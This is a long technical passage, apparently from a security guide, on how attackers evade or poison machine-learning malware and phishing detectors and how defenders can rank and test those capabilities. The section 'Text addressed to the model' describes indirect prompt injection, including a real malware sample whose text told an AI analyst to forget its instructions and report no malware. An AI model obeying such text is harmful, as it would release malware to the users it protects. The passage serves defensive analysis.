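Removing something from a sample is usually harder for the attacker than adding something. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a finished program automatically. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its author may not have. "Has the source code" therefore belongs in the precondition field of a removal entry.

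In network traffic, the changes an attacker can make depend on the type of attack. You et al. list what each type must keep to work. A flood must keep its rate high. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up a server with unfinished requests, must keep its rate low and its messages incomplete. Script injection has no strict rate, but its content must stay fixed. Sending fewer packets per second would ruin a flood but not an injection, so a single entry for "slows down traffic" would be wrong for one of them.

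Phishing pages and messages have to persuade a person, so the attacker is limited to small changes, as in image recognition. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of spam that carries a bank's logo. The attacker might alter the logo just enough that the filter no longer recognises it, but a customer must still take it for the bank's.

### The Cylance bypass

The best-known case of addition against a commercial product is the 2019 bypass of CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product then owned by BlackBerry that used a neural network to classify programs. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes how researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber appended text strings that the model associated with benign software to known malware, without rewriting the malware or changing what it did.

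The strings came from a video game. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Cylance's products appeared to give special treatment to files associated with the game. The researchers had their own copy of the product and could see its scores, which ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most benign. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999.

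Skylight then tried the method on 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek gives the success rate as over 83%, and Skylight reached 88.54% by adding the strings more than once. The CERT Coordination Center rounds the reported rate to about 85% and compares it with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Its note doesn't describe the files Cylance used, so we can't tell why Cylance's rate was lower. The center adds that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

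Skylight called the method a "universal bypass". The vendor, BlackBerry (2019), objected that the technique got past "one of the anti-malware components of the product" and only "in certain circumstances". By Skylight's own count, about one file in nine was still caught, so "universal" was too strong if it meant every file. BlackBerry's point about components is less convincing, because Skylight ran modified samples on virtual machines protected by the product and found that no other component stopped them.

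Skylight published on 18 July 2019 without giving Cylance a chance to prepare a patch. Three days later, Cylance issued a fix that added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features, added a check to the model for features with disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the particular strings Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from other fields, such as facial recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. It advised customers to keep other layers of detection.

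BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says that the company then asked SE Labs, an independent tester, to examine the latest version. On 7 September Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Skylight could not check the enterprise edition, which the vendor said it had fixed.

### When adding content cannot help

Skylight added strings to malicious files to get them past Cylance's model, much as Lowd and Meek added good words to spam to get it past filters. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a similar result for PDFs. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov inserted content into malicious files, which lowered their scores on a detector called PDFrate from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

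Because addition is such a well-defined class, a defender can build a detector that no addition will fool, whichever strings the attacker finds.

The detector has to be monotone, meaning that adding features never lowers its malware score. Formally, a detector f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′, where x ≤ x′ means that every feature in x′ is at least as large as the same feature in x. Suppose the product blocks a file z because its score f(φ(z)) is at or above the threshold τ, and an attacker turns z into z′ by adding content.

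1. Adding content lowers no feature, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′).
2. Since f is monotone, f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, and the product blocks z′ too.

The proof shows that adding to a sample won't work no matter how much the attacker adds or knows, even if she has the model's weights and unlimited queries.

It depends on the features as well as the model, as Gimenez and colleagues stress. The first line fails for any feature that measures a proportion. If 30 of the 100 readable characters in a file are digits, their share is 30%. Adding 200 letters lowers the share to 10% but leaves the number of digits at 30, so a feature that counted digits would be safe. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows malware, includes histograms that measure proportions and so have this weakness.

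Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector which withstands a given set of changes, however much the attacker uses them, is equivalent to a monotone detector working on suitably transformed features. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find those features for a particular product.

### Summed and maximum evidence

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the attachment scanner looks for three features and gives each a value, with positive values counting as suspicious:

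- a link to a newly registered website: +4
- a supplier's postal address: −2
- standard payment terms: −3

The scanner blocks a file that scores 2 or more. One version computes the score by adding up the values of the features present, and another uses the largest value.

| Attachment | Features present | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | Link | 4, blocked | 4, blocked |
| Fake invoice with added text | Link, address, terms | −1, delivered | 4, blocked |
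| Real invoice from a new supplier | Link, address, terms | −1, delivered | 4, blocked |

The attacker's additions cancel the evidence in the sum but can't lower the maximum. The last row shows the drawback of using the maximum, which is that the scanner blocks a legitimate invoice from a new supplier with a new website because nothing reassuring in the file can count in its favour.

A larger model usually keeps many maximums and combines them in a final step, which can lower the score even when no maximum falls. Suppose the scanner subtracts the strongest reassuring value from the strongest suspicious value. The fake invoice starts with 4 − 0 = 4. After the attacker adds the address and payment terms, it has 4 − 3 = 1 and gets through. The suspicious maximum stayed the same, but the reassuring one rose, and subtracting it lowered the score. To keep the guarantee, the final step must also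 be monotone, for instance by giving every maximum a weight of zero or more. A sum is safe too, if none of its terms can be negative.

### What the guarantee costs

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) made the first detailed measurement of how hard it is for an attacker to change a sample's features, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They assessed which features in 13 categories from an earlier Windows malware detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, importing an extra function is trivial, but removing one the malware uses may break it. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

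They then trained a monotone detector on these features and an ordinary detector on the full set. The data came from 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone detector caught 61.9% with a false positive rate of 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call the loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotone detector also used fewer features, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss was due to monotonicity.

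Running both detectors and blocking a file if either one flags it recovers most of the loss. In one combination, the monotone detector alone caught 56% of malware and the pair caught 73%, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker restricted to the changes Incer and colleagues judged easy could still evade the ordinary detector but not the monotone one, so she couldn't lower the pair's detection rate below 56%.

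Incer and colleagues' judgements about features can go out of date. They assumed that malware authors couldn't get a signature from a trusted company, so they could safely count a missing signature as suspicious. Microsoft later described several malware families whose authors had obtained valid signing certificates, often by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers that had never signed malware in their data, which helps, but a key stolen from one of those signers would defeat this safeguard. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates altogether.

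Microsoft added its first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' work, and ran them alongside its ordinary models. It acknowledged that the monotone models detected less malware overall. By the time of the Cylance bypass it had three, and it said that on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. It also called monotone models key to preventing attacks like Skylight's. The proof supports this for added strings, but Microsoft published neither a test of that attack nor the models' false positive rates.

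### MalSets

In November 2026 Herzog and colleagues presented MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware that gives up less accuracy. It starts from the list of text strings that a standard tool extracts from an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. It then works in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers.
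2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, which record different kinds of evidence.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value that any string in the app produced.
4. A final layer multiplies these maximums by weights that can't be negative and adds them up.

The second step can be as complicated as the designers like, because it handles each string separately. Adding a string can't change the values for the existing strings, so the maximums can't fall, and the final layer turns any rise in them into an equal or higher score.

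The text encoder addresses a different weakness, which is that most detectors of this kind have a fixed vocabulary, often the 10,000 most useful strings in the training data, and ignore all other strings. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Ignoring new strings is especially harmful to a monotone detector, because it can't use benign evidence and must rely on malicious evidence alone.

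The evaluation of MalSets used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. MalSets and 12 existing detectors were trained on apps from 2021, tuned on apps from the next six months, and tested on apps from the 30 months between July 2022 and December 2024. Each month, every detector received labels for 400 new apps, mostly ones it had classified with low confidence, to imitate the work of human analysts.

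Five attacks then tried to disguise the malware that each detector had caught. All of them added pieces of code from benign apps, up to 100 per sample:

- One picked pieces at random, with no knowledge of the detector.
- One picked at random from pieces that would change features the detector used.
- Two queried the detector and used its scores to guide their choices.
- One was Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack, which always chose the piece that lowered the score most.

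None of the five attacks ever evaded MalSets. The white-box attack succeeded 64% of the time against one of the existing non-monotone detectors and at least 95% of the time against each of the others. When Herzog and colleagues removed only the restriction on the final layer's weights from MalSets, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, as the subtraction example would suggest.

Herzog and colleagues were bound to get the zero if they had built the detector correctly, so the experiment is best read as a check on their implementation. The detector's accuracy without an attacker is more informative. They measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

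| Detector | F1 without an attacker | Evaded by the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone final layer | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Best existing detector | 43.6 | 100% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |
| Best existing monotone detector | 23.9 | 0% |

The guarantee lowers MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth. That is a large improvement on the older monotone detector, which follows Incer and colleagues' design, and MalSets also scored higher than ten of the 12 existing detectors. But its F1 score of 38.4 is low in absolute terms, about the same as that of a detector that caught 38% of malware and was right in 38% of its alerts. The unprotected detectors didn't do much better on this data, so a company would probably want to use MalSets alongside other tools, as Microsoft does with its own monotone models.

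The results also come from a single app store and a kind of feature that suits the method. For Windows programs, a list of strings is often only part of the model's input, and the rest may be byte histograms or header values. An attacker could target those features, so the guarantee would cover the product only if every feature met the condition in the first line of the proof.

### Entries outside the guarantee

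Herzog and colleagues say that attackers can feasibly use removal and obfuscation (disguising code without changing what it does), and that MalSets offers no guarantee against either. In the three-feature example, an attacker who hosts her sign-in page on a hijacked older website removes the +4. The scanner then has nothing suspicious left to count, so it delivers the invoice whether it uses the sum or the maximum.

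A defender can extend the guarantee to some re-encoding by treating equivalent forms as one feature. Gimenez and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces one file-handling function with another that does the same job. The count of the old function falls, which breaks the first line of the proof, but the combined count of both stays the same. An attacker can also easily switch from one packer (a tool that compresses or hides a program's contents) to another, so Incer and colleagues replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for any packer.

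This works only for equivalences the defender knows about. Gimenez and colleagues also built a system, ERDALT, that learns equivalences from examples of modified malware. They call it empirically robust because what it learns depends on the attacks in its training data.

Some detectors are guaranteed to resist other narrow classes of changes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes detectors verified to resist limited changes to a PDF's internal tree of objects, and reports that they were also harder to evade for attackers who ignored those limits. For products that watch a program as it runs, *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which a new line in the activity log can never lower the malware score. Adding harmless activity therefore doesn't help an attacker, but she might still reach her goal through different actions.

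For the attachment scanner, the capability list needs at least these four entries, even if the vendor has a proof for one of them:

- "Adds any amount of text or any number of pages." If the vendor says its detector is monotone, the tester checks that no feature falls when content goes in, including features computed by the parser.
- "Changes the order of pages or internal objects." The proof covers this only if the features ignore order.
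- "Shows the same wording in a different form, such as a picture." The detector needs a feature that treats the forms alike, or a separate test.
- "Removes wording, metadata or a type of link that the model finds suspicious." No addition-only guarantee applies, so the tester has to measure how many blocked files get through.

All four describe changes to a file that a trained model will classify. Herzog and colleagues warn that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker might add malicious features to benign apps that later enter the training data.

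## Listing the ways an attacker can influence training, labels and automated analysts

The capabilities listed so far help an attacker get one file past one model. She can also send files meant to change what the model's next version learns, or to mislead whoever reviews the alerts.

### Five routes into the training data

Suppose the attachment scanner's vendor trains on 200,000 newly labelled files a month. Some come from customer telemetry, the files that customers' scanners send back. Others come from active learning, in which a person labels the files that the model classifies with the least confidence. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how few files an attacker might need to insert.

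| Route | What she could insert | Share of the month's data | Check that might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer telemetry | 200 versions of one invoice, mailed to many customers | 0.1% of files | Group near-identical files and cap how much each group counts |
| Shared malware feeds | 100 files uploaded to a public exchange | 0.05% of files | Record each file's origin, then retrain without the feed and compare |
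| Votes of other scanners | Small changes to 100 files that make those scanners give the wrong verdict | 0.05% of labels | Scan again weeks later and hold back files with close or changing votes |
| Analysts' labels | 20 files that would fool a hurried reviewer, among 2,000 reviewed | 1% of analysts' labels | Have a second analyst relabel a random sample |
| Active learning | 100 of the 400 files the model asks about | 25% of requested labels | Pick some of the files for review at random |

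The last two rows show why a share of all the data can be misleading. Twenty files are 0.01% of the month's total, but the vendor may give its analysts' labels extra weight if it trusts its analysts more than outside scanners.

### Votes of other scanners

The antivirus engines on VirusTotal still rely heavily on signatures, so editing a few bytes of a file can change their verdicts while barely changing the features a learned detector uses. A detector that takes its labels from those verdicts then trains on nearly the same features with the wrong label.

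Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested this in both directions, making malware look benign to the engines and harmless programs look malicious. They ran 13 engines themselves and labelled a file benign only if none of them flagged it. They chose 60 target files, half of them malware, and added up to 100 mislabelled near-copies of each to the training data of eight detectors. With 100 copies per target, the retrained detectors misclassified 92% of the unmodified targets on average. With five copies per target, they misclassified 56%.

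The copies for all 60 targets together made up 3.7% of the training data, but the 100 copies for each target made up only 0.06%, which is a fair figure for an attacker with a single target. In separate tests with one piece of ransomware and one harmless program, 100 copies fooled all eight detectors. Average accuracy on ordinary test files hardly changed. The best of six published defences lowered the attack's success rate only from 92% to 82%.

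All of this assumes that the wrong labels reach the vendor, so the researchers also ran tests on VirusTotal, trying to get 30 harmless programs labelled malicious and 30 malware files labelled benign. The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the threshold of about ten at which many dataset builders call a file malicious. The malware went from 52 detections to 29, still above that threshold. The evidence is therefore stronger for getting a harmless file labelled malicious than for the reverse, and the defender should list the two capabilities separately.

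Yang and colleagues recommend recording where files came from, limiting near-copies and re-examining files with unstable labels, much like the first three checks in the table. They didn't test whether these checks would have stopped their own attack.

### What half a percent of wrong labels can do

If malware enters the training data labelled as benign, even a small amount may do serious damage. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five automatic tools to modify Windows malware and released 77,943 of the resulting files, 44,347 labelled by malware family and 33,596 by type.

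They then trained detectors on ordinary files plus some of the modified ones, varying how many they added and how many of those they mislabelled as benign. In the family-labelled part, a detector trained without modified files missed 26.1% of the modified malware held back for testing. A detector trained on data that included 0.5% mislabelled files missed 92.8%. Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary test files, so a vendor who checked only that score would not have noticed the difference.

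The result comes from an unusually narrow set of malware. A detector trained on the family-labelled part found only 28% of the malware in the other part, which suggests that it had learned features specific to a few families. In the more varied type-labelled part, the detector already missed 72.9% of modified malware before any poisoning, so poisoning had less room to make it worse. The held-back files were also made with the same tools as the poison, so the detector may simply have learned to treat traces of those tools as a sign of a benign file. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the modified files still worked.

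The same files made the detectors more robust when the labels were correct. Adding modified malware generally reduced the share that the detectors missed, even when one label in ten was wrong. A vendor who avoids unusual files altogether would lose this benefit.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, found a smaller effect in a simulated malware feed. When mislabelled malware made up 2.85% of the data, the detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. But the false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, because the threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. The model's ability to rank malware above benign files was almost unchanged. The mislabelled malware probably counted as false positives when the team set the threshold, which pushed it up. If so, a vendor could undo much of this damage by setting the threshold on files whose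 labels it has checked carefully.

They also tried a filter made of three models, each using different features, which admitted a file only if all three agreed on it. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily modified files, but lightly modified ones had done the most harm. It also rejected 15.5% of the clean data, which may include the new and unusual files that a detector needs to keep up with drift.

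### Analysts' labels and active learning

Feedback is too valuable for a vendor to solve the problem by ignoring it. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a detector that retrained every day on labels from analysts' investigations. In a trial on one kind of attack, it found ten attacks that a version without retraining missed, and it raised 77 fewer false alarms. The developers weighted the feedback and their synthetic training data one to one. If that ratio applies to each set as a whole, one wrong label among 50 feedback labels carries 1% of the total training weight.

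Some systems act on a label immediately. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a detector that compares new code with a database of known samples and adds a sample to the database as soon as an analyst confirms it as malware. A mistaken confirmation can affect the next verdict before anyone has tested the change.

Other systems assign most labels without a person. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes an approach in which analysts label the files the model is unsure about and the model labels those it is confident about. An attacker whose malicious PDF gets a confidently benign score would evade this month's model and add a wrong label to next month's training data.

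Even correct labels don't always help the detector recover. Herzog and colleagues repeated their Android experiment with a white-box attacker who modified all the malware from January 2022 onwards. The modified apps could now be among the 400 that analysts labelled each month, and the analysts always labelled them correctly. In one version, the attacker stopped modifying an app as soon as the detector classified it as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector was also confident enough not to send the app to an analyst.

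| Detector | F1, no attacker | F1, attacker stops at "benign" | F1, attacker also avoids review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, the best existing detector | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| HCC, another existing detector | 38.1 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| MalSets without the monotone layer | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The white-box attack always succeeded against DRMD when the modified apps stayed out of its training data, but only 26% of the time after it trained on some that analysts had labelled. HCC got the same number of correct labels and became nearly useless. When the attacker avoided review, HCC and MalSets without its monotone layer did worse, but DRMD did slightly better, so a defender can't assume that analyst review gives a fixed amount of protection.

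### Attacks on drift detectors

Many vendors use a separate model, a drift detector, to choose which files an analyst should review. It flags samples unlike the training data, on the assumption that the main classifier is most likely to be wrong about those. An attacker then has to deal with both models, since the drift detector may send an analyst a file that the classifier labels benign.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies an attacker who targets both a malware classifier and its drift detector. The classifier was a small neural network, and the detector was either CADE or Transcendent. In most tests, an analyst could inspect the 500 most unusual files each month, from pools of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and used it to build surrogate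 models. She then looked for one change she could apply to any malware. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier called the file benign and the file stayed out of the analyst's 500.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, success rose from 78% with the smallest change to 100% with the largest. When CADE was added, success could fall as the change grew. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of the benign training files, and a large change pushed the malware past that centre until it was unlike anything CADE was trained on.

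Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes. It measures distance from the boundary between malicious and benign, so a file deep on the benign side looks typical even if no real benign file resembles it. A defender who switches from one drift detector to the other therefore needs to rerun the test.

In the poisoning attack, the attacker applied the same change to benign files and let them enter the training data with correct labels, so that the classifier would learn to treat the change as a sign of a benign file. The high success rates overstate what poisoning added. On the Windows data, the largest change evaded the classifier 100% of the time both with and without poisoning. With the smallest change, a thousand poisoned files raised success from 78% to 86% for one surrogate and lowered it by five points for another. When the drift detector used the same kind of network as CADE,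 adding more poison sometimes reduced the attacker's overall success, because the network had to distinguish the many poisoned files and moved them away from the benign centre.

The researchers changed feature values rather than building working files, though they allowed only increases and, on Windows, changes to only 17 of 2,381 features. A case study by He et al. also found that drift detection was good at spotting modified malware. A drift detector is thus an obstacle for attackers, and the ability to evade it deserves its own entry: "makes a malicious file look ordinary enough that no analyst reviews it".

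### Making the product block harmless files

An attacker may want the product to raise alarms, perhaps to get a competitor's software blocked or to keep analysts too busy to notice a malicious file. He and colleagues class missed malware as a failure of integrity and excessive false positives as a failure of availability, and found that published attacks frequently target integrity.

A list concerned only with missed malware leaves these attacks out because its tests measure the attack success rate on malicious samples that the detector originally caught. Those samples include no harmless invoices, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether an outsider can get one blocked.

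Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, showed how an attacker might get harmless Android apps flagged as malware. They put small, inactive pieces of known malware into the apps, in a place that common feature extractors don't read. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them.

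They then simulated the effect on detectors trained with such labels. With the detection rate held at 95%, poisoning 1% of the training data raised a neural network's false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.8%, and poisoning 20% raised it to 13.9%. For a detector built from decision trees, the same amounts of poisoning raised the rate from 0.6% to 0.7% and 3.0%. General disruption therefore required poisoning a large share of the training data, at least for the decision-tree detector, which had fewer false positives.

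Targeting one app took far less poisoned data. Five altered copies of TikTok, labelled malicious and making up 0.015% of the training data, made three detectors block the real app at a 1% false positive rate. The attack was less reliable at a stricter 0.1% rate. Lan and colleagues made the copies by changing feature values and assigned the labels themselves, so the experiment shows how sensitive the models are but doesn't cover the work of getting the files into a vendor's data.

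One wrongly blocked app among thousands barely changes the overall false positive rate. To catch such an error, a vendor needs a list of files that the product must never block. For the attachment scanner, that list would include the invoice templates of the company's main suppliers.

An attacker can flood analysts with alerts without any poisoning. Suppose the analysts can review 200 files a day, and an attacker sends 600 harmless PDFs a day that score just above the alert threshold. The queue grows by at least 400 files a day until somebody starts closing alerts in bulk. Systems that refer doubtful cases to people are especially exposed. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) describes one in which several copies of a language model judge a program and send it to a person if they disagree too much. This improved accuracy in the paper's tests, but anyone who can produce files that make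 the copies disagree can create work for the reviewers. None of these studies measured the effect on analysts' time, so a defender should mark flooding as feasible until someone has tried it on the team's own queue.

### Text addressed to the model

An attacker can give instructions to a language model through the files and alerts it reads. The attacker can put a sentence in a PDF instructing the model to report that the file is safe, or put similar text in a subject line, a file name or a comment in a program, any of which may end up in an alert. The NIST taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection. An ordinary detector would only count the words in such a sentence, but a language model might follow the instruction.

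In 2025 the security company Check Point described malware containing text of this kind. The text told the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and answer that it had detected no malware. The program also gathered information about the computer and set up a hidden network connection, but it looked like a trial run. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls it the first documented case of malware designed to trick AI-based security tools, and reports that the attempt failed.

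The case strongly suggests that malware authors have thought of the attack. Because it involved only one sample, with crude text, it is weak evidence that language models resist the attack.

The usual defence is to separate data from instructions. Developers can mark where the file begins and ends, tell the model to treat everything inside as evidence, and train it to ignore commands found there. These steps make hidden commands less likely to work but don't guarantee that they will fail, because the model reads the instructions and the file as one sequence of text and still has to distinguish between them.

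Limits outside the model are firmer. If the model can only fill in a form with a few fixed answers, hidden text can still make it choose the wrong answer but can't make it forward an email or delete a log. A company could also let the model raise alerts but never close them. Hidden text then couldn't clear a file the ordinary detector had blocked, for much the same reason that added words can't lower a monotone detector's score. But companies mostly buy automated triage to close alerts, so this rule removes a large part of its value.

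Separating instructions from evidence doesn't protect a model from false evidence. An attacker could include a forged note saying that the finance department had already approved the invoice. The note contains no instruction, so a model may correctly treat it as evidence and still accept the false claim as true. The only remedy is to check the claim against something the attacker didn't write, such as the company's own payment records.

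### Two entries for the attachment scanner

If the company adds a language model that reads blocked attachments and releases those it classifies as harmless, the capability list needs an entry for this model as well as one for the vendor's label feed.

| Field | Label feed | Language-model analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The outside scanner votes that the vendor uses as labels | The model that reviews blocked attachments |
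| Action | Gets copies of a supplier's harmless invoice labelled malicious, so that the next model blocks the real one | Adds text to a malicious PDF that persuades the model to release it |
| Precondition | The vendor trains on files and votes from a public scanning service | The model reads text from the file and can release it without a person |
| Knowledge | Which service the vendor uses | That a language model reviews files, but not its instructions |
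| Feedback | The scanners' votes at once; the effect on the product after the next update | Whether the file arrived |
| Budget | 100 uploads in a month | Fifty files in total |
| Evidence | Demonstrated on VirusTotal with Windows programs and Android apps; not yet tried with PDFs | Found in real malware in 2025; that attempt failed |
| Test | In a copy of the training pipeline, add 5, 25 and 100 mislabelled copies, retrain, and count how many genuine invoices the new model blocks | Add commands and false claims to a fixed set of blocked malicious PDFs, and count how many more the model releases than before |
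| Owner | The vendor's data engineer | The head of the company's analyst team |

The company can't run the first test itself because only the vendor has the training pipeline. The company can still keep the entry, ask the vendor for the result, and send its suppliers' real invoices through the scanner after each update to see whether they arrive.

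## Deciding which capabilities to defend against first

The capability list for the attachment scanner could easily grow to fifty entries, and an engineer may need several days to test one of them properly, so the company has to choose which to test first. Published research is a poor guide because researchers are drawn to new or powerful attacks, even though a criminal only needs one that works.

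### What phishers did to one detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known case for defending against simple attacks first. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients to fool a model.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) uses data from a security company's commercial phishing detector, which relied on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The paper examines a small subset of the others closely, and its website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used tricks that security teams have known for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted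 Glasses* (2024) gives blurring, cropping and misspelling as examples.

The experts saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so this evidence would miss any page optimised well enough to get a confidently benign verdict. The team acknowledged the limits of its case in its slides, where its answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the attack that used more queries.

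Researchers rarely measure that kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

An attacker may also gain little by fooling a model. In a case study of Facebook's spam detection system, the early layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker has trouble working out which changes helped.

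### When optimisation is the easy route

Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest way to do harm, but offer Gmail as an exception, because fooling its public file-type model was less work than writing malware that hides its behaviour from a specialised scanner. They add that people who write malware often lack the skill to attack a model, so their imagined attacker finishes the malware first and disguises it afterwards, which means different people in a criminal market could do each job.

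Their experiment shows that a capable attacker would have had good reason to use gradients, but not that any criminal did. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still wrote that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, though they were citing Apruzzese's earlier work and had not searched again.

Both sides assume that attackers use the easiest method that works. For most products, that is probably blurring a logo or adding a page of padding, but a vendor that publishes its model's weights can make optimisation easy too. Each product therefore needs its own ranking of capabilities.

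### What the ATLAS cases show

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is the obvious place to look for attacks that have happened. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies, each broken into steps that refer to those techniques.

In one case study, Kaspersky researchers attacked their own company's malware detector. They worked out the detector's features from software on the user's computer, labelled a set of files with the detector's verdicts, and trained a surrogate model on them. They then used gradients to alter malware until it evaded the surrogate, and most of the altered files also evaded the real model. A defender can list each of these steps as an attacker capability and ask which would be easiest to block.

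MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the maturity label "feasible" to techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting, so an attack that nobody has tried needs a different label, such as "untried". Cunningham (2026) reports that the catalogue now has a maturity filter, which is convenient, but each label covers every kind of AI system. A technique may be labelled "realized" because criminals used it against a chatbot, even if nobody has used it on a malware scanner.

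The July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue has 68 case studies, 50 marked as exercises and 18 as incidents. Eight concern detectors of malware, phishing or malicious network traffic. Five of those are exercises, in which researchers successfully attacked Cylance, Proofpoint, Kaspersky and two Palo Alto Networks detectors. Some of the methods were simple. For example, a Palo Alto Networks team attacked a model that recognises the machine-generated domain names infected computers use to contact their controllers. Inserting a single string into the names cut the detection rate below 25% for all 16 malware families tested.

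The three incidents are less impressive:

- In 2020 somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware file to VirusTotal. Several vendors began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. MITRE treats this as poisoning, but the uploader is unknown and the motive is a guess.
- In 2022 phishing pages with altered logos fooled a model that recognises brands by their appearance. Other parts of the same product caught them. MITRE cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this case, so it isn't independent evidence.
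- In 2025 Check Point found the malware with text addressed to language models, which didn't work.

None of these is a demonstrated case of a criminal getting working malware or a phishing page past a complete product. MITRE's label "incident" doesn't necessarily mean a criminal was involved, since it also covers a case in which researchers found a facial recognition company's code exposed. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined an earlier version of the catalogue and well-known papers, and found that many "real-world" attacks involved no malicious actor, or that such an actor would have no clear reason to try them.

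### Attacks that leave no record

Those counts don't measure how often attacks occur, because researchers publish their successful attacks, while a criminal's successful attack raises no alert and may never be discovered.

The same bias affects a company's own logs, where a little arithmetic can correct for part of it. If a method gets past the scanner with probability s and the log shows b blocked attempts, the number of attempts was probably about

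n = b / (1 − s)

If tests show that padded PDFs get through a scanner 15% of the time, and the scanner blocked 340 of them last year, then attackers sent about 400 and about 60 got through. For a method that works 99% of the time, four blocked files would also suggest about 400 attempts. A method that always works would leave no blocked files in the log, however often attackers used it. These estimates assume that real attackers succeed about as often as the testers, but they may succeed more or less often.

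Analysts can also look for missed attacks by checking a random sample of delivered files. If they check 300 PDFs and find nothing malicious, up to 1% of all delivered PDFs could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. A company that receives 10,000 PDFs a week could be missing up to 100 malicious files a week.

### Attackers who use AI

The evidence that attackers use AI is now strong. The evidence that it helps them evade learned detectors is much weaker.

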